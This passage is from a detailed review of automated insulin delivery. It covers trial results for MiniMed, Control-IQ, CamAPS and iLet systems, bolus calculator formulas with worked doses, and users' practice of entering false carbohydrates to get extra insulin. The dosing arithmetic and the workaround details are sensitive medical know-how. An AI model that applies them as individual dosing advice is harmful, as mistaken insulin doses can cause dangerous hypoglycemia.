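
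The FLAIR trial enrolled 113 people aged 14 to 29 at seven centers in the US, Germany, Israel and Slovenia. Participants used one system for 12 weeks and then the other, in random order. FLAIR was more open than many closed-loop trials, which admit only people who already use diabetes technology. According to McDermid (2020), 20% of participants had been injecting their insulin, 38% had not been using a continuous sensor and only 13% were already on the 670G. All but two completed the trial.

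| | Baseline | 670G | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime glucose above 180 mg/dL | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Glucose below 54 mg/dL, all day | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| Time in range, all day | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Time in range, midnight to 6 a.m. | 58% | 70% | 74% |
| HbA1c (reflects average glucose over 2–3 months) | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Time in automated mode | – | 75% | 86% |
| Total daily insulin | – | 50 units | 55 units |
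| Share of insulin given as boluses | – | 49% | 64% |

The overnight figures come from Cai's article *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms*, and the HbA1c and insulin figures come from Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas 'user-friendly' option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020).

The trial had two main outcomes. Time with high glucose during the day was 3.0 percentage points lower with the successor (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.0). For time below 54 mg/dL, the researchers needed to show only that the successor was not worse by more than 2 percentage points. That was a lenient test, since participants spent less than half a percent of the day that low to begin with. The result was much stronger than required, because the whole confidence interval (0.02 to 0.11 points lower) favored the successor.

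One participant had an episode of severe hypoglycemia while using the successor. MDedge's *Automated insulin delivery system 'getting better and better'* (2020) reports that this person had manually given extra insulin and that the investigators judged the event unrelated to the study treatment. Nobody developed diabetic ketoacidosis, the dangerous build-up of acids that follows a severe lack of insulin.

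Boughton and Hovorka report that the 670G's successor also produced fewer alerts and fewer exits from automated mode. More time in automated mode probably explains only a small part of the better glucose control. If the 670G's gain of 6 percentage points in time in range came entirely from the 75% of the time it was automating, another 11 points of automated time would add about 0.9 points at the same rate, but the actual difference was 4. This rough estimate suggests that what the successor did while automating mattered more than how long it stayed in automated mode.

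Automatic correction boluses made up 36% of the bolus insulin delivered by the 670G's successor, or nearly 13 units a day. Users gave themselves about 22 units a day in boluses with the successor, compared with 24 or 25 with the 670G. They did nearly as much as before, while the software covered more of what they missed. This could also prevent some of the exits from automation that forgotten boluses caused on the 670G.

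### Time in automated mode on newer systems

Studies of newer systems report much more automated time than the early studies of the 670G. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal Trial* reports that 157 adolescents and adults using the 670G's successor averaged 1.2 exits from automated mode a week. MDedge, which puts the average at 1.3, reports that users started 29% of the exits and the device started the rest, most often because the sensor was not working. By those figures, a typical user chose to leave automated mode about once every two or three weeks.

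MDedge also reports 1.2 exits a week in a New Zealand trial of the same system. The most recent results here come from *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 study of 83 young people on the 780G, none of whom dropped out.

| System | Participants | Time in automated mode |
|---|---|---|
| 670G | 105 children aged 7–13, over 3 months | 81% (median) |
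| 670G | 52 Australian children, at 6 months | 63% |
| 670G's successor | 157 adolescents and adults, over 3 months | 94.9% |
| 670G's successor | 60 people in New Zealand, including 20 children | 96% |
| 780G | 83 children and adolescents, at 6 months | 92.9% |
| Control-IQ | 168 people aged 14 and over, over 6 months | 90% (median) |

These groups differ in age, support and experience, so small differences between rows mean little. The successor's pivotal trial, for example, required at least six months of pump experience. FLAIR recruited people who struggle with glucose control, and its 86% may be a better guide to what a clinic can expect from teenagers.

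Even with automation active 92.9% of the time, the pump runs without it for about 1.7 hours a day on average. Users still need working manual settings, a glucose meter and the ability to calculate a dose, though they will have less practice at calculating doses than 670G users had.

### When users should switch to manual themselves

Sometimes the user should turn off automation even though the pump reports no fault. The clearest case is high glucose with ketones, acids the body makes when it lacks insulin and burns fat instead of glucose. Boughton and colleagues advise users to switch to manual mode and give larger correction doses of insulin under their sick-day rules, the plan for illness agreed with their clinic. They should stay in manual mode until the ketones have cleared and glucose is stable.

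Users who suspect a problem with the infusion set (the tubing and small tube under the skin that carry the insulin) are advised to give the correction with an insulin pen and change the set. The reason for using a pen is that another bolus through a blocked or leaking set may not reach the body either.

The controller measures only glucose, so it cannot reliably recognize problems such as a forgotten bolus, influenza or a leaking infusion set, which can all cause the same rise in glucose. Sensors in current insulin systems do not measure ketones. Pumps sound an alarm when pressure builds up behind a blockage, but insulin that leaks onto the skin meets no resistance and so does not trigger the alarm. In the Qatar study, four infusion blockages and two episodes of influenza led to high glucose.

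An infusion failure also makes the controller's record of active insulin wrong. Boughton and colleagues point out that the algorithms assume steady delivery and absorption. In the earlier example, the person's pump can give up to 4.2 units an hour. If the infusion set comes loose and the pump runs at that limit for two hours, the software records more than 8 units, none of which has entered the body. A controller or bolus calculator that subtracts this insulin may calculate that no correction is needed, even though the user needs one.

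The controller has no record of a pen injection unless the system lets the user enter it, so automation could add insulin on top of that dose. This is another reason to stay in manual mode until the injected insulin has mostly worn off.

Disconnecting the pump for a shower or swim can create a similar false record. Boughton and colleagues advise users to suspend delivery if the pump will be off the body for more than 15 minutes. Otherwise the software counts insulin that has dripped away as delivered, and its later estimates of the user's needs may be wrong. They add that some people may need to leave automated mode or suspend insulin for some cardiovascular exercise.

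All this depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and early systems made that harder by sounding so many alarms. Boughton and colleagues tell new users to keep only the alarms that serve safety, particularly those for low glucose, and to silence others overnight, because they worry that people who hear alarms constantly will stop responding to them. The advice is sensible, but a user who silences high-glucose alarms overnight may sleep through the first hours of an infusion failure, so users need to know which alarms must stay on.

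### In hospital and under anesthesia

A hospital patient may be too ill, confused or sedated to take over when the system stops automating. American Diabetes Association guidance has for some years supported letting patients keep using their own pumps and sensors in hospital if they are well enough to manage them. Under that approach, the device stays on only while the patient can supervise it, and the clinical team must reassess that ability as the patient's condition changes.

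In its warnings for the 780G, MiniMed similarly advises against pump therapy for people who can't see or hear well enough to recognize the pump's signals and alarms. The warning concerns lasting impairment, but patients under general anesthesia temporarily can't recognize signals or alarms either. They also can't respond to a request for a fingerstick, notice the symptoms of low glucose or eat to correct it.

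Somebody else must take over supervising the insulin system before the patient loses consciousness. The anesthesiologist can measure blood glucose but may never have used that model of pump. A parent may know the pump well but be unable to enter the operating room. If nobody on the team can operate the pump, it is safer to stop it and give insulin by another route, usually into a vein. The team must start the replacement insulin promptly, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours without insulin.

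Running a closed-loop pump and an insulin drip at the same time is risky because the pump's controller has no record of the insulin staff give through the drip, so it may keep adding its own. Surgery can also reduce blood flow to the skin, where the sensor takes its readings and the pump delivers its insulin.

Childbirth provides some evidence that automation can continue during hospital care. Boughton and Hovorka describe a trial of the Cambridge algorithm in 16 pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. In the trial's continuation phase, women used the system day and night, including during labor and delivery, and spent 69% of the time in the tighter glucose range recommended for pregnancy. That figure appears to cover the whole phase, of which labor was a small part. A woman in labor is also usually awake and often has a partner present who knows the pump, so the result is little evidence about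 running the same system under general anesthesia.

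## Mealtime doses, manual corrections and workarounds by patients

Users of a hybrid closed loop make dosing decisions every day, even when the automation runs without interruption. They start each mealtime bolus and can usually add manual corrections. Some also enter false information into the pump to get insulin it would not otherwise deliver.

### The mealtime dose formula

A pump's bolus calculator works out the mealtime dose from the user's entries and the stored settings. The basic formula is:

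dose = C/R + (G − T)/S − I

C is the carbohydrate in the meal, R the meal ratio, G the current glucose, T the target, S the sensitivity factor and I the insulin on board. The person in the earlier worked example has a ratio of 9 grams per unit, a sensitivity factor of 34 mg/dL per unit and a target of 110 mg/dL. If this person is about to eat 54 grams of carbohydrate, with glucose at 178 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin on board, the dose is 6 units for the meal plus 2 for the high glucose, minus the 1 unit still active, which comes to 7 units.

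Pumps differ in how they subtract insulin on board. Pinsker, Church and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, explain that Omnipod 5 keeps separate totals for meal and correction insulin. Insulin left from an earlier meal bolus can reduce only the correction part of a new dose, while insulin left from earlier corrections, including automatic delivery above the basal need, can also reduce the meal part. With 3 units on board instead of 1, the person above would get 6 units if the 3 came from an earlier meal and 5 if they came from corrections. The distinction makes sense because the earlier meal may still be raising glucose, so its insulin may still be needed.

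Patients' carbohydrate estimates are often wrong. Stechova, Hlubik and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients*, compared the estimates of 35 people, none using a closed loop, with a nutritionist's calculations. The estimates were off by more than 12 grams for 56% of cooked meals and 44% of uncooked ones. For the person in the example, 12 grams requires 1.3 units of insulin, enough to move glucose by about 45 mg/dL. The researchers chose cooperative patients and retrained them first, so other users may do worse.

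### When the software reduces the dose

If glucose is below target, the correction term is negative and reduces the dose, which clinicians call reverse correction. At 76 mg/dL with no insulin on board, the person above would get 5 units for the meal instead of 6.

Omnipod 5 can also adjust the dose for the glucose trend. In an example from Pinsker and colleagues, rising glucose increases a dose from 4.0 to 4.8 units. The calculator can raise a dose by at most 30%, but it can cut one by up to 100% when glucose is falling, so it may recommend no insulin for a meal. The user can change the recommendation before delivery.

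The 780G's "safe meal bolus" feature reduces a mealtime bolus when the software predicts low glucose. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (Resi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), a position statement by Italian diabetes specialists, compares this and similar features. The table combines its account with that of Pinsker and colleagues.

| System | What can reduce a mealtime dose | Can the user refuse? |
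|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Predicted low glucose | No, the feature has no off switch |
| Omnipod 5 | Reverse correction; falling glucose | Yes, by turning reverse correction off or editing the dose |
| Control-IQ | Reverse correction below 110 mg/dL | Yes, for this reduction |
| CamAPS FX | Reverse correction near or below target | Only in part, by changing the glucose settings or leaving the glucose value out |

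Resi and colleagues aren't fully consistent about Control-IQ, because they also mention reductions that its users cannot override. Leaving out the glucose value on CamAPS FX is close to a workaround, because the user withholds a true reading to get a larger dose.

Users sometimes have good reason to refuse a reduction. For example, glucose may be falling because of a walk that has just ended, and the calculator cannot detect that the fall is about to stop. But the calculator's record of earlier boluses is more reliable than most people's memory. Letting the user edit the dose makes use of both the user's knowledge and the calculator's record, as long as the screen shows why the recommendation is lower.

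### Manual corrections on top of automatic delivery

Because insulin acts slowly, a user whose glucose stays high may add a manual correction while much of the automatic insulin has yet to take effect. Boughton and colleagues published a 24-hour record of one user's glucose, automatic delivery and manual boluses in which such corrections caused hypoglycemia. One record can't establish how often this happens, but they consider hypoglycemia likely whenever a user adds corrections to what the algorithm delivers.

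A calculator that ignores automatic insulin makes the mistake easy to make. Suppose the person in the example is at 246 mg/dL and the controller has delivered 1.5 units above basal in the past hour. The full correction is 4 units, so 2.5 more would be enough. Boughton and colleagues warn that some calculators count only earlier boluses, and such a calculator would recommend all 4. The extra 1.5 units could take glucose about 51 mg/dL below target, to 59. The controller can only compensate by withholding basal insulin, which would take almost an hour and a half at 1.04 units an hour. Omnipod 5 avoids this error because its calculator counts automatic insulin above basal.

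Late mealtime boluses carry the same risk. If someone eats without a bolus, the controller delivers more insulin as glucose rises, so a full mealtime dose half an hour later covers food that automatic delivery has already partly covered. Boughton and colleagues note that the risk grows with the delay. Users therefore need to know that a late bolus should be smaller than the one they missed.

Users may be especially likely to overlook automatic insulin at night. In the 780G's pivotal trial, automatic corrections made up 22% of all bolus insulin over the day but 66% during sleeping hours, according to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal Trial*. A user who wakes with high glucose and gives a manual correction may not know that the pump has been giving corrections for hours.

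Resi and colleagues report that CamAPS FX and another commercial system, DBLG1, let users record food eaten to treat low blood glucose, while the 780G, Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 do not. On the 780G, the rapid rise in glucose after a sugary snack can trigger automatic insulin corrections and cause a second low.

### How often users change or skip doses

In the study by Pinsker and colleagues, 25 participants wore Omnipod 5 for two weeks in manual mode, with the automation off. In the first week they typed fingerstick values into the dose calculator, and in the second the calculator imported the sensor reading and trend. The median participant delivered 89% of doses as the calculator recommended in the first week and 91% in the second.

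Participants varied widely, and about a quarter departed from the recommendation for more than a quarter of their doses. Participants gave six or seven boluses a day, and even the typical participant changed or bypassed the recommendation roughly twice every three days.

These participants probably followed the calculator more closely than most users do. They already knew the pump from its pivotal trial, and the researchers phoned each week to check that they were using the calculator as instructed. Several of the researchers worked for Insulet, the manufacturer. In the Czech study by Stechova and colleagues, only 3 of 20 pump users always used their calculator, and 8 never did. Neither study shows how often people change doses while automation is running, when they have less need to correct by hand but also know less about how much insulin the pump is giving.

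Resi and colleagues cite research on people who inject their insulin, in which missing two mealtime doses a week was associated with an HbA1c 0.4 percentage points higher. Automation may reduce that effect, and it may also change what people do at meals. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* followed young people who moved to the pump's most aggressive settings. At the first follow-up, the number of meals they entered had fallen from 4.15 to 3.82 a day, and automatic corrections had risen from 0.14 to 0.17 units per kilogram of body weight a day. The fall in entered meals could mean either that participants skipped more boluses because the pump compensated automatically, or that they ate fewer snacks.

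A much larger sample is available for one permitted form of override, the Boost mode on CamAPS FX. Among 7,464 users, the median was 4.3 uses a week. Many people with automated insulin delivery evidently still want to intervene several times a week.

### Entering carbohydrate that nobody ate

Users of several systems enter carbohydrates they have not eaten and do not plan to eat, usually to bring down high glucose. These "fake carbs", as users call them, are a workaround to get a dose the device would not otherwise deliver.

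How a false carbohydrate entry works depends on the system. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* explains that the open-source program Loop forecasts glucose partly from the carbohydrate the user enters. A false entry raises the forecast, so the controller delivers more insulin for a predicted rise that does not happen. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women using open-source systems, a 46-year-old AndroidAPS user described entering false carbohydrates when changes to her basal rate had not worked. Afterwards, she said, "the Loop reacts a little more aggressively."

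Users of the MiniMed 780G can change the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio but not the insulin sensitivity factor, so the meal screen is the obvious way to get more insulin.

Entering carbohydrates that were not eaten is dangerous because the system delivers insulin with no food to offset it. For the person in the example, a false entry of 27 grams would produce 3 units, enough to lower glucose by about 100 mg/dL. False entries also make the record that the clinic uses to judge the meal ratio and diet less reliable.

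The best data on patients announcing carbohydrate they have not eaten come from 29 children and young adults who started the 780G insulin pump at a Turkish clinic. *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* (Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared the carbohydrate they announced to the pump with what they recorded in three-day food diaries. At three months, participants announced an average of 221 grams a day but recorded 185 in their diaries. At six months, the averages were 230 and 184 grams. The researchers "speculate" that participants entered food they had not eaten to deal with high glucose after forgetting a dose.

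Incomplete diaries could produce the same gap between announced and recorded carbohydrate. Median recorded intake was about 1,500 kcal a day, which looks low for a group with an average age of nearly 13, so participants may well have left food out. But they weighed their food, and two dietitians checked the records. Recorded energy also barely changed between the start and six months. If the diaries were equally incomplete throughout, under-recording alone would have produced a gap from the beginning, but the researchers report that announced and recorded carbohydrate agreed before automation started.

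The figures for that first comparison are inconsistent. The paper gives 119 grams announced and 187 recorded, a gap far too large for its statistical test to have found no difference. The 119 is probably a misprint, but readers cannot check it, and the best argument against under-recording depends on it.

The gap has other possible explanations. The diaries cover three days, and the paper does not give the period for the pump figures, so participants may have eaten less on the days they were recording. They may also have overestimated real meals, or inflated them on purpose to get a stronger bolus, without inventing any. The gap at six months averaged 46 grams, with a standard deviation of 91 grams between participants, so a few heavy users of false entries could account for much of it. False entries are a plausible explanation, and the interviews confirm that people make them, but the study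 cannot show how much of the gap they caused.

Atik-Altinok and colleagues suggest that entering false data into the pump may be worsening glucose control. Their evidence is that, at six months, participants who got a smaller share of their energy from carbohydrate tended to spend more time with low glucose. This correlation was one of many they calculated, and it doesn't directly test the effect of false entries. The group's median time in range rose slightly, from 79% to 81%.

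*Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* (Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues, 2018) gives some idea of what an inflated carbohydrate entry does. Ten people ate a breakfast with 45 grams of carbohydrate on two occasions. The closed loop dosed for 35 grams on one and 65 on the other, which raised the median bolus from 4.8 to 8.4 units. Another ten ate a larger breakfast with a similar overestimate. Time with low glucose did not differ significantly for either meal, but all three episodes of hypoglycemia followed overestimates, three to four hours after eating.

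This is limited reassurance, because the system could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and it capped each mealtime bolus at 21% of the person's daily insulin. Insulin-only pumps cannot use glucagon to counter excess insulin. The participants had also eaten a real meal, whereas someone who enters a snack they did not eat has no food to offset any of the dose. The timing of the lows suggests another risk, because by then the user may be asleep or have forgotten the entry.

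### Why pregnancy specialists accept false entries on one pump

Pregnancy makes the temptation stronger. Resi and colleagues give a target range of 63 to 140 mg/dL and recommend fasting glucose of 70 to 95 mg/dL, but the lowest target on the 780G is 100 mg/dL. The 780G gained European approval for use in pregnancy in July 2025, but users still can't turn off the safe meal bolus. The specialists found that a stronger meal ratio often didn't make up for the safe meal bolus's reduction in insulin. They therefore accept that women may announce more carbohydrate than they plan to eat, with the extra amount depending on the stage of pregnancy and the woman's insulin sensitivity.

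For CamAPS FX, the same specialists warn against relying on false entries after meals and prefer an openly declared manual bolus. CamAPS FX also offers lower targets and the Boost mode, so its users have other ways to ask for more insulin. Their positions on the remaining systems form a less tidy pattern:

| System | Where the statement accepts false entries | Where it warns against them |
|---|---|---|
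| MiniMed 780G | At meals and at bedtime | – |
| CamAPS FX | – | After meals |
| Control-IQ | At bedtime | For corrections after meals, especially in sleep mode |
| DBLG1 | For late peaks after meals and high glucose overnight | – |
| Omnipod 5 | At bedtime, and after meals once earlier insulin has had time to act | – |

The differences seem to reflect clinical habit as much as engineering. Resi and colleagues describe their document as expert opinion, reached without a formal consensus procedure, and acknowledge that no randomized trial has tested a protocol of inflated meal entries on the 780G. Their evidence for the practice includes a series of six pregnancies. They also assume a motivated patient whom an experienced team follows closely, unlike a teenager who enters false snacks without supervision. Atik-Altinok and colleagues, writing about children and young adults, want clinics to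 tell users not to trick the system.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of false entry. When a woman has agreed a false entry with her clinic, for a meal she is actually eating, it is a crude substitute for a setting that the pump lacks. An entry made in frustration an hour after a meal adds more insulin on top of insulin that nobody has counted. If the manufacturer let users decline the reduction openly, there would be little need for the first kind.

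### Boost and Ease-off

The Boost mode on CamAPS FX is a sanctioned way to ask for more insulin. It increases insulin delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses and leaves the glucose target unchanged. The controller still responds to every new reading, and Boost stops when glucose reaches the target. A false carbohydrate entry delivers the whole extra dose at once, whereas Boost adds insulin in small amounts, so the controller can stop adding it when glucose starts to fall.

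Ease-off does the opposite, for exercise or a risk of low glucose. It also raises the target and stops insulin altogether below 126 mg/dL.

*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) was the first safety analysis of Boost. It used eight weeks of data from 76 participants in four trials, aged from early childhood to 80. They spent 3.18% of the time below 70 mg/dL on days with at least 30 minutes of Boost and 3.28% on days without it (difference −0.10 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.07). Time above 300 mg/dL was higher on Boost days (2.4% against 1.0%), most likely because people use Boost when their glucose is already very high.

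The comparison covers whole days, so it includes many lows that came after Boost ended, though a low after midnight would count toward the next day. It can't show whether Boost worked, because nobody knows what glucose levels would have been on those days without it.

*Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024), the larger analysis, covers the 7,464 users mentioned earlier. They started Boost at an average glucose of 229 mg/dL and typically used it for 65 minutes. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.0% during Boost and 2.1% when neither Boost nor Ease-off was on. This comparison is biased in Boost's favor because someone who starts at 229 mg/dL is unlikely to go low within an hour. Because insulin acts with a delay, many of the lows that Boost might cause would occur after it ended, and the analysis would not count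 them as Boost time.

Users started Ease-off at an average glucose of 114 mg/dL, often before any low, and then spent a median of 7.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL. They chose it when they expected to go low, so the 7.0% is weak evidence of whether Ease-off helped.

Royston and colleagues found one episode of severe hypoglycemia while Boost was running, which they attribute to an excessive manual correction the user had made shortly before starting Boost. The episode also shows that Boost loses part of its safety advantage when a user adds it to a large bolus, because the controller can withdraw the Boost insulin but not the bolus.

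The two analyses together are reasonable evidence that Boost is safe as people use it. Independent confirmation would help, since Roman Hovorka, who worked on both, has declared that he is a director of CamDiab, the company that makes the app.

### Trust and giving up control

Interview studies suggest that many users want to share control with the system. Ware and colleagues summarize several in which people using different closed loops wanted to work with the system on unusual days, such as during illness. Even users of systems that learn from experience wanted to be able to give the algorithm new information when it was not aggressive enough. Some who had used Boost felt that it helped the system handle minor illness.

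Other people expect too much of the automation. Before starting the 780G, some of the young people at the Turkish clinic believed that automatic corrections would make carbohydrate counting less important. Most thought they could eat as much junk food as they liked without their glucose going too high or too low. But recorded diets changed little over six months.

People who are good at managing their diabetes can find it hard to let the automation work. Boughton and colleagues describe interviews with health professionals who had expected technically able patients to do best in a trial. The professionals said that some of these patients interfered in ways that could worsen their glucose control, while some patients they had expected to struggle did well because they left the system alone. These are impressions, not measured results, but they led Boughton and colleagues to oppose choosing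 patients by apparent aptitude.

Patients can also lose trust in an algorithm because of their own mistakes. Patients in the Czech study used the bolus calculator less after it gave several bad recommendations, which often came from their own carbohydrate errors. The researchers then tried an app that asked 15 of the patients only to pick the type of breakfast and confirm its usual size. The participants could reject its advice but accepted all 105 recommendations, and their glucose after the meal was in the target range 95 times. They had to write down a reason for any refusal, which may have made it easier to agree.

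## Outcomes in trials, from hybrid to fully closed-loop insulin

In trials of automated insulin delivery, the software usually starts adjusting the insulin at the same time as the patient stops making some of the dosing decisions. Most trials measure only the combined effect of these changes on glucose. Only the few that keep the software the same and change what the patient has to do bear on authority. This section presents the results in order of how much work the patient still does, starting with hybrid systems.

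### Hybrid systems against manual dosing

In the main trial of Control-IQ, which lasted six months, researchers randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. Boughton and Hovorka report that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Control-IQ users also spent less time with low glucose than the control group, and nobody in the trial had severe hypoglycemia. Every participant finished the trial. According to UVA Health, whose university developed the algorithm, one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis because of a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump.

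Both groups had a pump and a sensor, so the difference between them comes mainly from automation. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of seven randomized trials, found a gain of 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97), with similar effects during the day and at night.

The Australian trial, *Six Months of Hybrid Closed-Loop Versus Manual Insulin Delivery*, had a weaker comparator. For 26 weeks, 120 adults either used a hybrid closed loop, the MiniMed 670G, or decided their own doses from fingerstick readings. Time in range rose from 55% to 70% with the closed loop and stayed at 55% without it. HbA1c and treatment satisfaction also improved. There were 17 serious adverse events in the closed-loop group, 9 of them related to the device, and 13 in the control group.

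The 15-point gain is not directly comparable with Control-IQ's smaller one, because the closed-loop group also received a glucose sensor they could act on, and about half of the participants had been injecting their insulin and so gained a pump as well. In a network meta-analysis in the 2023 review by Lakshman and colleagues, closed-loop users spent 17.9 percentage points more time in range than people who injected insulin and used fingersticks, but only 8.8 points more than people who already had a pump and sensor. By that estimate, about half of the benefit of switching from injections to a closed loop comes from the pump and sensor, which on their own leave every decision with the patient.

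*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 38 children used a hybrid closed loop, a pump and sensor without automation, and a pump whose only automation was withholding insulin when it predicted low glucose. The closed loop increased time in range by 8 percentage points in preschoolers and 15 in school-aged children compared with no automation, and by 6 and 14 compared with the pump that could only withhold insulin. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from letting the software give more insulin, which is also the power that manufacturers restrict most tightly.

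Severe events are too rare for any one of these trials to show whether closed-loop systems make them more or less common. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of trials and user experience, lists these events by trial. Across five of those trials, with 432 participants, there were seven episodes of severe hypoglycemia with a closed loop and six with the comparison treatment. Ketoacidosis occurred four times with a closed loop and never with the comparison. Adding the Control-IQ trial brings the ketoacidosis total to five with a closed loop and none with the comparison.

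This imbalance deserves more attention than it usually gets. Some trials put twice as many people on the closed loop as on the comparison treatment, which would account for part of it, and with so few events, chance could account for the rest. But most of the comparison patients wore pumps too, so both groups faced the ordinary risk of a blocked or leaking infusion set. In *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review of insulin automation without meal announcements, Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) also mention concern that ketoacidosis may be more common with automation than with a pump and sensor alone.

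*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports lower rates of both severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis over 12 months than in historical data, which is somewhat reassuring. But diabetes care has changed in many other ways since the historical data were collected, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall is due to Control-IQ.

### Open-source automation and studies without a control group

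CREATE, the first randomized trial of an open-source system, assigned 97 people to either a modified version of AndroidAPS or a pump and sensor for 24 weeks. Lakshman and colleagues report that time in range was 14 percentage points higher with AndroidAPS. It rose from about 61% to 71% in the AndroidAPS group and fell from about 58% to 55% in the control group. Time in range rose by a similar amount with Control-IQ, so CREATE's larger difference between groups isn't evidence that the open-source algorithm outperforms the commercial one. CREATE tested only one version of the software, so it can't show what happens when users rewrite the algorithm themselves.

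England's National Health Service piloted hybrid closed loops in people with much higher glucose. Crabtree, Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes and above-target HbA1c*, followed 570 adults at 31 centers. All had an HbA1c of at least 8.5% despite using a pump and a sensor. After a median of about five months on the system, their time in range had risen from 34.2% to 61.9%. Their average HbA1c had fallen by 1.7 percentage points from 9.4%, and 94.7% of users felt the system had improved their quality of life.

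A rise of nearly 28 points is two to three times what the randomized trials found, probably in part because these patients had more room to improve. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much they would have improved anyway. The pilot admitted only people with a high HbA1c, and some of them must have been in an unusually bad period that would have passed. They had also agreed to try a new system and received training with it. Their sensors changed too, because the old ones gave a reading only when scanned and a closed loop needs continuous readings.

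Dropout is less of a problem here. The main results cover the 520 participants who were still using the closed loop at follow-up. If the other 50 had not improved at all, the average gain would still be about 25 points.

The gains also seem to last. *Hybrid closed loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes* (Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 33.7% to 60.4% over a longer follow-up in England. The share of people with impaired awareness of low glucose fell from 16.6% to 9.2%. This matters for any system whose user is expected to take over, because someone who doesn't feel a low coming depends on the sensor and its alarms.

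The 2026 trial of twiist in type 2 diabetes calls for the same caution. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and often makes too little of it, and many patients eventually need insulin injections. Bellini reports that 307 adults who already used insulin wore twiist for 13 weeks. Their time in range rose from 57% to 73% and their HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 0.9), with no severe hypoglycemia. These changes from the start of the trial include the effect of joining a trial and receiving new equipment. The narrow confidence interval makes the size of the HbA1c fall fairly certain, but not how much of it twiist caused.

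### Reporting a meal's size instead of its carbohydrate

iLet users report only a meal's relative size. In the system's main trial, which appeared in 2022, researchers assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet or to their usual insulin treatment with a sensor for 13 weeks. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the iLet. Severe hypoglycemia was somewhat more frequent, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years against 10.8, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

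That result shows that people can get the usual benefit of automation without counting carbohydrate. The trial had no group that counted carbohydrate on the iLet, so it didn't measure what counting would have added.

In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024) compared carbohydrate counting with simplified meal announcement on CamAPS FX. Forty-three people aged 12 to 20 completed two three-month periods in random order, using the same pump, sensor and algorithm throughout. They entered grams of carbohydrate in one period and tapped one of four icons, for a snack or a small, medium or large meal, in the other. The medium icon stood for the person's average meal over three days, and the snack, small and large icons stood for 25%, 50% and 150% of that average.

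Time in range was 69.9% with the icons and 70.7% with counting. The estimated difference was −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 1.1), within the 5-point loss that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Time with low glucose was similar.

Counting may have added so little because the participants did it badly. In a quiz with pictures of 16 dishes, they were off by an average of 23 grams per dish, or about half the true amount, and mostly guessed too low. The controller also made up for some of the imprecision. With the icons, increased automatic delivery raised total insulin by about 2.4 units a day. Participants using the icons still had to remember to bolus for every meal, and they started about as many boluses a day (3.5) as they did with counting (3.7).

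In a later trial of the MiniMed 780G, Petrovski and colleagues, who ran the Qatar study of the 670G, assigned 34 adolescents to enter fixed, personalized amounts of carbohydrate or to count precisely. After 12 weeks, time in range was lower with fixed amounts (73.5%) than with counting (80.3%). The counting group did unusually well for teenagers, which suggests that they counted more accurately than the Swiss participants, so using fixed amounts instead would lower their time in range more. The two algorithms may also differ in how well they correct for a wrong estimate. Even so, 73.5% is above the 70% that guidelines recommend, so a teenager who hates counting could reasonably choose fixed amounts.

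Lal and colleagues describe a trial in 32 adults in which participants on AndroidAPS entered a standard 50 grams for each meal. Their time in range was 79.2%, against 73.4% with conventional treatment. This result may not add support for simplification, because the conventional treatment had no automation, and the automation could account for the whole difference.

### Fully closed-loop trials from Cambridge

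CamAPS HX is the fully closed-loop counterpart to CamAPS FX. Its developers have tested it mainly in people struggling with manual treatment. In *Fully Closed-Loop Glucose Control Compared With Insulin Pump Therapy* (2023), 26 adults with type 1 diabetes and an average HbA1c of 9.2% used CamAPS HX for eight weeks and a pump with a sensor for another eight, in random order. A second trial used the same design with 24 adolescents. Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues (2025) give its main result in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*.

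The team has also tested the system in type 2 diabetes. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) compared it with standard insulin treatment over eight weeks. An earlier 20-day trial included 26 people on dialysis, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*.

| Participants | Fully closed loop | Comparison | Comparison treatment |
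|---|---|---|---|
| 26 adults, type 1 | 50.0% | 36.2% | Pump and sensor |
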